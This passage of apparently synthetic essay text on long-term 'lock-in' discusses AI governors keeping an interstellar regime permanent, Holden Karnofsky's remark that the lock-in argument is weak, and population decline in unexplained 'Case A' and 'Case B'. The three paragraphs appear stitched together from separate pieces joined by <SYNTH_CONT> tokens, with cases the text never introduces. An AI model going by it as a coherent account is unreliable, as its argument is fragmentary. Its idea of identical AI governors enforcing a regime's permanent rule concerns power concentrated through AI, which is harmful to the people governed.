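Rivals might reappear if the regime expanded to other stars. A message to even the nearest star takes more than four years, so distant settlements would have to govern themselves. If each could defend itself easily, one that drifted from the regime's aims could break away without fear of conquest. The regime might prevent this by sending identical AI governors everywhere, but permanence would then depend again on how reliably they stayed identical.

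The argument for extremely long lock-in is also fairly new. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky calls it one of the weakest parts of his case that this century could shape life for billions of years, and describes his main discussion of it as "pretty hand-wavy". At the time he could point only to some informal notes by Riedel, who later co-wrote the fuller argument with Finnveden and Shulman. Their paper makes the technology more plausible, but whether any group would gain enough power to use it, and want to, is a separate question.

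Case A also could not last if its population kept halving each generation, because ten million people would dwindle to about one in 23 more generations, or roughly 700 years. Case B has the same problem, since its population also fell because people had small families. Either state can be permanent only if the people in it, or the systems that look after them, stop the decline. Otherwise the population will go extinct.
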